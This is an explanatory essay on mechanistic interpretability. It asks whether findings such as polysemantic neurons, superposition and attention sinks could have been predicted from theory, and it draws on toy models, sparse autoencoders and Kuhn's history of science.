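# Internal mechanisms of neural networks that no theory anticipated

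## What it means for a mechanism to be unanticipated

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers set the weights by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps until the network does well on a body of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanism" for the organisation inside a network that produces a particular behaviour. This covers the values the network computes while running (its activations), the units that carry information in them, and the operations that transform them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such mechanisms.

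Several findings about the internals of neural networks appear to have surprised everyone. Single neurons respond to unrelated things. Some tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a language model processes, receive a large share of attention whatever they mean. A few activations are thousands of times larger than their neighbours. When researchers remove one component, others seem to compensate, and certain vocabulary entries make a model behave erratically. The historical record can show whether anyone predicted these findings, which matters for judging how much of a network's internals people will miss if they reason only from first principles.

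### One sentence through a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer language model is trained to predict the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists". A good model predicts "has" next, which agrees with the subject, "report", and not "have", which would agree with the nearest noun. The formulas below follow *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) and describe the Llama family of open models. Other models differ in detail.

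A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. A rare word like "Impressionists" may well be split into several, but we count it as one here, which gives five tokens. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of $d$ numbers, in an embedding table that has a vector for every entry in the vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every later stage adds its output.

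The stages are blocks. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. Every block updates the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ in the same way:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + F(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{h}))$$

A block can only add to the residual stream, so whatever it contributes stays there until a later block adds its opposite. After the last layer, the stream equals the original embedding plus the sum of the blocks' outputs.

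Norm stands for normalisation, a rescaling that keeps training stable. Llama models use RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert$ is the length of the vector. (A learned scale for each channel is missing from the formula because it can merge into the weight matrix that follows.) The result always has length $\sqrt{d}$. A block therefore receives the direction of the residual stream and no information about its overall size. LayerNorm, an alternative common in earlier transformers, first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, giving $\gamma \odot (\mathbf{h}-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

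An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, which turn the normalised vector at position $i$ into a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. The head then scores every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n}\exp(s_{in})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}} + m_{ij}$$

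Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The term $m_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It equals 0 when $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ when $j > i$, and since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, no token can draw on tokens that come after it. The remaining weights are all positive and sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, which a last matrix maps back to the width of the residual stream. (Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that scores can reflect distance.)

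Suppose that at "Impressionists" an attention head gives weight 0.7 to "report" and spreads the other 0.3 over the remaining tokens. The head then adds mostly the value vector of "report" to the residual stream at that position, and that vector may encode that the noun is singular.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. In its classic form it computes $W_{\mathrm{out}}\,g(W_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the normalised stream at one token and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of $g(W_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x})$ are the neurons. There are typically three or four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Llama models use a gated variant, $W_{\mathrm{down}}(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\mathbf{x}) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\mathbf{x})$, which applies SiLU to one projection of the input and multiplies the result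 entry by entry with a second projection. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the stream at "Impressionists" matters for predicting the sixth token. Because that stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logit of "has" into the direct contributions of each head and feed-forward block. The final normalisation complicates the split slightly because it depends on the whole stream, so researchers usually hold its rescaling factor at its value from the original run.

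### What designers choose and what training settles

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what the builders of a network specify: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. Everything in the walk-through above belongs to the architecture, apart from the values in the matrices. The task for a language model is next-token prediction, which means making the following quantity small over the training text:

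$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $x_i$ for the $i$-th token. The learning rule in its simplest form is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which moves every weight a small step, scaled by $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If the training text contains the sentence about the Impressionists, the loss falls when the model gives "has" a higher probability. The objective doesn't specify how the model should do this. Looking for the subject would raise that probability, but so would a crude rule that favors singular verbs after the opening "A report".

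Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers can measure every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which biologists cannot do with a brain, yet they still lack an account of what models learn. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the learning process. Its ingredients interact nonlinearly across a very large number of dimensions, and nobody has a simple description of what natural data look like.

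### Reasoning from the design, and looking inside

Top-down reasoning means inferring what a network must contain from its architecture, objective or data, before examining its internals. Some of these inferences are certain. For example, in any model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, regardless of training.

Other inferences rest on an assumption about performance. If a model reliably continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" and "Two reports about the Impressionists" with "have", information about whether the subject is singular or plural must get from the start of the phrase to its last token. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so attention heads must move this information, either directly or through the tokens in between. This prediction about the network's internals required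 no experiment, but it doesn't specify which heads move the information, how many are involved, which layers they are in, or what form the information takes along the way.

General theory has not yet closed that kind of gap. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about first-principles theory, which they compare to physics, while they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory has had successes, such as rules that let engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. But they concede that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that no framework can robustly predict the exponents of scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing budget. They expect a mathematical theory of learning to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

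People also reason about a network by asking how they would do its task themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to distrust this. Image models tend to recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, and some identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A language model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 beats humans at predicting the next token, so even for this task, which defines a language model, the way humans do it is a doubtful guide to how the model does it.

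In bottom-up discovery, someone inspects or intervenes on a trained network and finds a mechanism they had not predicted. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two working styles. Some researchers reverse engineer the network by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Others start with a concept they expect the network to use and look for the part that matches. The second style can confirm or refute an expectation, but it is poorly suited to finding a mechanism nobody expected.

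The simplest method is to read the activations. Researchers run text through the model, record the vectors, and check what they vary with. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the recorded values. A probe on the stream at "Impressionists" might tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly. That would show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. They report a similar gap in human vision, where an object's category can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

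Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative, and measures how the model's output changes. For the example sentence, a natural measure is the gap between the logits of "has" and "have". If ablating an attention head reduces the gap from 3 to 1, the head accounts for 2 of it, at least in the sense that the model does that much worse without it.

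The choice of replacement matters because setting a component's output to zero may give later blocks an input unlike any they received in training. Using the component's average output over many texts is usually less disruptive. A third option, known as activation patching, is to copy in the component's output from a run on a different sentence. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and measures success.

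The head in the example also contributes directly to the gap, and splitting the logits measures that contribution without any intervention. The effect of ablating the head may differ from its direct contribution, because every later block takes the altered stream as input and computes something different in response. Neuroscientists know this problem from zebra finches. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, while permanently destroying the same region causes only a temporary deficit. An ablation can show that a component matters under the conditions of the test, but several explanations of what the component does may fit the same measured effect.

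Expectations also shape what researchers find when they look inside a network. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) describes chemists who bombarded uranium and tested mainly for heavy elements because they expected to make them. They investigated the reaction for almost five years before reporting that one product seemed to be barium, a much lighter element. A team that trains probes only for grammatical number could similarly miss other features that the network represents.

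### Three grades of surprise

The statement that nobody anticipated a mechanism can cover quite different histories, and it helps to give them separate names.

A mechanism is *unstated* if, before it was found, nobody had claimed on record that networks of this kind would contain it. X-rays are a good comparison. Kuhn argues that Röntgen and his contemporaries could not have predicted them from their theories, although those theories did not obviously rule them out. Physicists already accepted visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation. X-rays still shocked them, because laboratories all over Europe had been using cathode ray equipment on the assumption that it did not produce such rays.

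A mechanism is *unassembled* if the parts of a prediction of it were already in print but nobody had applied them to the network in question. The parts should be specific claims from which the mechanism follows by a short argument. Otherwise the label would fit every mechanism, since the softmax formula and the training objective were public before anyone trained a large language model. New methods can also have parts that were already in print. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, a recent tool for separating activations into more readable pieces, build directly on decades of work in sparse coding.

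A mechanism is *overlooked* if somebody predicted it definitely enough for an experiment to contradict the prediction, and the people who later found it did not know of the prediction or did not use it. An old remark that is merely compatible with the finding is not enough. Kuhn's best-known example of an ignored forerunner is Aristarchus, who placed the sun at the centre of the heavens some eighteen centuries before Copernicus (also cited in LitCharts' study guide to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*). The term is not meant to settle who deserves credit for saying something first, a question the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) also set aside in his history of repeated rediscoveries.

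The three grades count differently as evidence about top-down reasoning. An overlooked prediction is a success for top-down reasoning and a failure of reading or communication. An unassembled prediction suggests that reasoning would have been enough if anyone had done it. Only an unstated mechanism leaves open the possibility that reasoning could not have predicted it. That verdict is also the least secure of the three, because one forgotten paper can overturn it and no literature search can rule out such a paper.

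It can also be hard to date a discovery. A phenomenon usually enters the literature under the name given in one influential paper, but others may have observed it earlier. Kuhn uses oxygen to show why a discovery may have no clear date. Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and thought it was nitrous oxide. A year later he thought it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists of the time believed burning bodies gave off. By 1777, Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas. Kuhn argues that discovering something means recognising both that it exists and what it is, which can happen years apart.

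Judging whether a theory anticipated a mechanism in a neural network requires knowing both when the mechanism was first observed and when it was named. An observation that predates the name is still a bottom-up discovery, so it does not count as anticipation. An explanation that appeared between the two dates may look like a prediction even though its author had already seen the data.

A mechanism that nobody predicted in writing may still have been predictable. It was predictable, in the useful sense, if someone could have derived it from the architecture, objective and data, with the knowledge of the time and without a trained network to look at. Rerunning the training doesn't count as prediction, even though the same code, data and random seed would produce the same network apart from small numerical differences, because it involves training the network again.

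The main evidence that a mechanism could have been anticipated is a derivation produced after its discovery. Such derivations deserve some suspicion, because the people who produced them knew the answer and could choose assumptions that led to it. A derivation is much stronger evidence if it also yields a new prediction, for instance that the mechanism will vanish if designers change a particular formula, and somebody then makes the change and checks. The lack of any derivation is weaker evidence that a mechanism could not have been anticipated. Theorists have mostly worked on the dynamics of training and on coarse averages, as Simon and colleagues describe, so for many mechanisms the lack may mean only that nobody has tried to derive them.

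## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

For about a century, neuroscientists mostly tried to understand nervous systems by working out what individual neurons respond to. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) recounts the successes of this "neuron doctrine", including the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches, cells in the visual cortex that detect edges, and single neurons that appear to represent abstract concepts. Researchers began studying artificial networks the same way. Several early studies of image classifiers reported neurons that each responded to one feature, meaning one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve, a colour or a dog's snout.

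A network's architecture also gives a reason to expect one neuron per feature. In a linear layer, rotating the activations doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer's weights apply the opposite rotation, so there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to correspond to features. But in a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such coordinates a privileged basis and argue that they encourage features to line up with neurons but don't guarantee it.

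In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated individual neurons with the images that most activated random combinations of neurons. The two sets looked about equally coherent. This suggested that single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations, though it didn't show that any neuron responded to unrelated things. Black and colleagues think that Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 and Olah and colleagues in 2017 were perhaps the first to explicitly report neurons that did, in image classifiers. Researchers now call these neurons polysemantic.

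In InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers often study, neuron 233 of layer inception5a responds to dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats. Black and colleagues also show a neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and prepositions such as "of" and "by".

Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and looking for groups among them. People see patterns easily, so the method needs a control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Bolukbasi and colleagues ran in 2021 on BERT, an early transformer. Annotators found a pattern 80% of the time in the sentences that scored highest on a given coordinate. They found one 82% of the time in the sentences that scored highest on a random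 direction, and 14% of the time in randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate seemed to have three incompatible meanings, depending on which body of text the sentences came from. A list of top examples is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron represents, whether the examples seem to share one meaning or several.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that polysemantic neurons are common because networks store more features than they have neurons, an idea called the superposition hypothesis.

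### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction, and the strength of the feature determines how far the activations move in that direction. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition means using overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions also appear slightly active or slightly suppressed.

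Elhage and colleagues tested whether training ever produces this arrangement, using a network small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high $S$ makes the features sparse, which means that they are rarely active. The network squeezes the features into $m$ numbers, with $m < n$, and then tries to reconstruct them:

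$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column $\mathbf{w}_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

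In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always active, but began to store more of them as they became sparser. It first stored less important features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. At high sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions with others.

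The loss explains why the ReLU matters. For the linear version it has roughly this form:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls when the network stores a feature, and the right-hand sum rises when two directions overlap. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With a ReLU, the interference term for an input where only feature $i$ is active at full strength becomes $\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_i + b_j)^2$. Negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. The ReLU and bias fail to remove interference when several features are active, but sparsity makes such inputs rare.

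### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case, which Shi and colleagues also use, places three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{w}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of these is $-\tfrac12$. With the biases at zero and every active feature at strength 1, the network produces the following outputs.

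| Active features | Scores before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the error. When two are active, the network outputs the right two features, but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so no decoder could distinguish the result from that of an empty input.

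The first number in $\mathbf{h}$ is $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$, so this neuron responds to all three features. A value of 0.5 could mean that feature 1 is active at half strength, or that features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength. Someone who recorded only this neuron would call it polysemantic, although the two numbers in $\mathbf{h}$ together distinguish those cases.

Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often features are active. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, is active with probability $p$ independently of the others, and is equally important. The network could give two features a dimension each and drop the third, for an average squared error of $p$. It could instead put two features in an opposite pair and give the third its own dimension. The pair then fails only when both its features are active, for an average squared error of $2p^2$. The triangle's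 average squared error is $\tfrac32(p^2 + p^3)$. Dropping a feature gives the lowest error when $p$ is above one half, the pair when $p$ is between one third and one half, and the triangle when $p$ is below one third. For features active 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 1/66 of the error from dropping a feature.

The best arrangement changes abruptly as $p$ crosses these values. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They mapped it for two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity of both and the relative importance of the second. The second feature tends to go unrepresented when it is unimportant, and it replaces the first when it is very important. Between these extremes, the two features share the dimension if they are sparse enough. Trained models roughly matched the boundaries that the researchers calculated by comparing the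 arrangements.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of this work. The Redwood group found that the map of phases looks quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the two-feature case without biases, which revealed another regime. When both features are important and often active, the network gives them nearly the same weight and confuses them. He also showed that one of the apparent jumps is a smooth transition.

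The hidden layer in these experiments has no ReLU, so its coordinates are neurons only in a loose sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another model to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 ReLU neurons. When features were active all the time, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were active one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, some neurons in the layer responded to one feature and others to several, as in real networks.

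### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. If two features each lie along one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers both features perfectly, even when they are active together. Elhage and colleagues point out that a code can involve every neuron in every feature and still contain no more features than dimensions. Rotation is an especially natural explanation for mixed responses in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, but less so for those in feed-forward neurons, where the nonlinearity singles out one coordinate system.

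Mixed neurons can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes associate several features with the same neuron, and regularisation that favours sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism, which they call incidental polysemanticity, in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

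Scherlis and colleagues (2022) kept the assumption that room is scarce but described the competition differently. They assign each feature a capacity, which is roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1/2 and each feature in the triangle has 2/3, and the capacities total at most the number of dimensions. Training allocates capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. In the model, very important features receive a full dimension, unimportant ones receive nothing, and those in between may receive a fraction. Shi and colleagues explain that fractions appear only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much rare large values dominate, exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. By that rule, features that are either on or off can share dimensions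 if they are on less than about 21% of the time.

This threshold differs from the ones in the triangle example because Scherlis and colleagues used a different loss. Features in their model tend to overlap in one large block, while those in the ReLU model tend to form small figures such as pairs, triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model, and the comparison supports that suspicion. Scarce room and sparse features seem to lead to sharing fairly generally, but the arrangement depends on other details and can't be predicted from those two conditions alone.

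Widening a layer should also affect the mixing differently depending on its cause. If neurons mix features because the layer has too little room, a wider layer should reduce the mixing for a fixed set of features. Mixing that arises by accident or from rotation could remain. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

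### Searching for the hidden features

Elhage and colleagues compared their model's results with observations of real networks. The later layers of InceptionV1 contain more polysemantic neurons, as expected if complex features are rarer than simple ones. Neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which fits if that layer distinguishes many rare uses of the same token. Both facts were already known, so explaining them did not test the model as a prediction would have.

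Adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to fool a network, offer a better test. An attacker could combine many small interferences to produce a wrong answer. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with small classifiers and found that successful attacks closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempts failed. For trained image transformers the evidence is correlational, so the link is well supported only where experimenters control the features.

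The main attempt to find superposed features in real language models uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reverses the squeezing in the toy model. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ and rebuilds it from a long list of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{a}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{a} + c_i)$$

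Training learns the directions, the vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$ that detect them, and the offsets. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{a})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers usually call the $F$ units latents, to avoid assuming that each one is a real feature of the model.

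In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences and Arabic script. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers could steer the model's behaviour by changing such latents, which is better evidence of what a latent represents than a list of the inputs that activate it most.

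Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found only some of the model's features and had no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture the model's own computations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

The number of latents, $F$, is weak evidence for superposition because the researchers choose it. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues (2025), who generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 latents scored better on the objective, which combines error and penalty, than the best autoencoder with two latents. The objective can therefore favour many latents even when the data contain only two underlying features.

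Researchers have also tested whether readable latents reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent from examples of where it activated, then used the description to predict where else it would activate. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for the trained models and the random copies, especially at larger sizes.

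A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Heap and colleagues did find that latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The scores did not capture this effect of training.

Shi and colleagues report a similar result for the autoencoder itself. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept parts of an autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on one test of editing the model's knowledge. But Makelov and colleagues found that a frozen version was clearly worse at controlling a known circuit in a language model. Learned directions therefore seem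 to matter for some purposes, but the common scores are a poor way to tell which.

Even well-trained latents may divide the model's activity in misleading ways. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to detect words that begin with S, but it does not activate on "short". A separate latent for that word signals the first letter instead, and removing it when the model processes "short" sharply lowers the score of the correct first letter. Chanin and colleagues (2025) call this absorption. In their simplified example, absorption lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the training objective can reward it.

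Sparse autoencoders find directions that are often easier to describe than neurons and that sometimes control a language model's behaviour. This is good evidence that much of the model's activity can be described using only a few directions at a time. Superposition also requires that the model's own features outnumber its dimensions and remain readable. The directions an autoencoder finds cannot establish this while their number and boundaries depend so heavily on the autoencoder.

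### Who could have predicted it

Elhage and colleagues wrote that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea". In 1986 Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which each concept activates many units and each unit helps represent many concepts, which is close to a definition of a polysemantic neuron. Smolensky (1990) showed how to store symbolic structures as patterns spread over many units, and analysed the interference between overlapping patterns. Researchers working on Hopfield networks, a kind of artificial memory from 1982, had already faced the trade-off between storing more patterns and keeping them separate.

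These authors mostly described codes that a network could use, and didn't claim that training an image classifier would produce neurons that respond to both dog noses and metal poles. Some evidence even suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues recount that when Hinton (1986) trained a network to learn distributed representations, its neurons encoded interpretable features.

The term "distributed" was also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with sixteen objects that combine four shapes and four colours. A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons is distributed because two neurons together identify each object, but each neuron still has a clear meaning. A binary code that uses four neurons to label the sixteen objects is distributed in a much stronger sense. Only the stronger sense resembles superposition, but many people who used the term may have meant the weaker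 one.

Sparse coding also came close to predicting polysemantic neurons. Olshausen and Field (1996) modelled natural images as sums of a few elements from a large collection, a method that also accounted for the edge filters of the visual cortex. As Heap and colleagues note, this amounts to finding superposition in visual data. But the elements were mixed in the pixels, and each model neuron stood for only one of them. Someone who expected deep networks to work the same way would have predicted that each neuron responds to one thing, as the neuron doctrine led people to expect. To predict polysemantic neurons, they would have had to treat the network's activations, and not just its input, as a mixture to be separated.

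Compressed sensing supplied the mathematics for that step. By 2006, Candès, Donoho and others had shown that a vector of $n$ numbers with only $k$ nonzero entries can be recovered from about $k \log(n/k)$ suitable measurements. A million possible features with 50 active at once would need around 500 measurements, up to a constant factor. But the recovery method searches for the sparsest vector that fits the measurements, whereas the next layer of a network applies one matrix and one simple nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues cite a recent result that a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly with the square of $k$. The classical theorems also assume a suitable set of measurements and don't establish whether training would find one.

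Neuroscientists had seen mixed neurons in the brain and called this mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of task variables, such as what an animal saw and what it has to do next. They argued that nonlinear mixing makes the population's activity higher-dimensional, so a simple readout can separate more situations. This explains why mixing might be useful even when there are plenty of neurons for the variables, but not how a layer could store more features than it has dimensions. Orhan and Ma (2015) also found that some kinds of mixing make the individual variables harder to recover.

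The nearest forerunner was a result about word embeddings. Arora and colleagues (2018) proved, under a simplified model of text, that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of a vector for each meaning. They recovered the separate meanings by sparse coding, much as later researchers did with sparse autoencoders. Their claim covered only words in an embedding table, and researchers had already reported polysemantic neurons in image classifiers by the time they published it.

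The ideas needed to predict superposition were therefore available well before the observations of 2016 and 2017. Overlapping patterns interfere, sparse signals survive heavy compression, and many features of images and language are rare. Comparing $p$ with $2p^2$ for an opposite pair takes one line of algebra. Superposition fits the grade "unassembled" better than "overlooked", because none of these earlier ideas included a claim about neurons in trained deep networks that an experiment could have contradicted.

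With too few dimensions, a linear network does best by keeping the most important combinations of features and discarding the rest, so theorists had good reason to expect the same of slightly more complicated networks. Elhage and colleagues already suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but they still described the effect of adding a ReLU as surprising. Researchers who had found neurons that each responded to one recognizable thing also had little reason to look for another theory.

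Someone who put the parts together could have predicted that training should tend to make neurons polysemantic if features are sparse enough and outnumber the dimensions. But they could not have identified neuron 233 or worked out how many features a layer holds, because that depends on how often each feature occurs in real data and how much it helps the network. Elhage and colleagues listed measuring those quantities among their open questions.

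## Tokens that absorb attention without carrying meaning

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT's 144 attention heads and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a token that BERT's input format places at the end of each passage. A typical input of 128 tokens contained two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64 of the total. Attention weights had looked easier to interpret than neurons, since a head that links objects to their verbs should put most of its weight on verbs. Some heads did behave this way, including one in which direct objects attended most to their own verbs 87% of the time.

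Researchers call a token an attention sink if it draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In most language models, this is the first token of the text.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. For example, the head that linked objects to verbs attended mostly to the separator when the current word was not a noun and so had no verb to be linked to. When heads processed the separator itself, they put more than 90% of their attention on the two separators. Clark and colleagues reasoned that heads would have spread it widely if the separator were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read.

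They tested this by calculating how much a small change in each attention weight would affect the loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss. This supports the idea that the separator contributes little to a head's output. But the calculation varies one weight while holding the others fixed, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the separator were removed and its attention went to other tokens.

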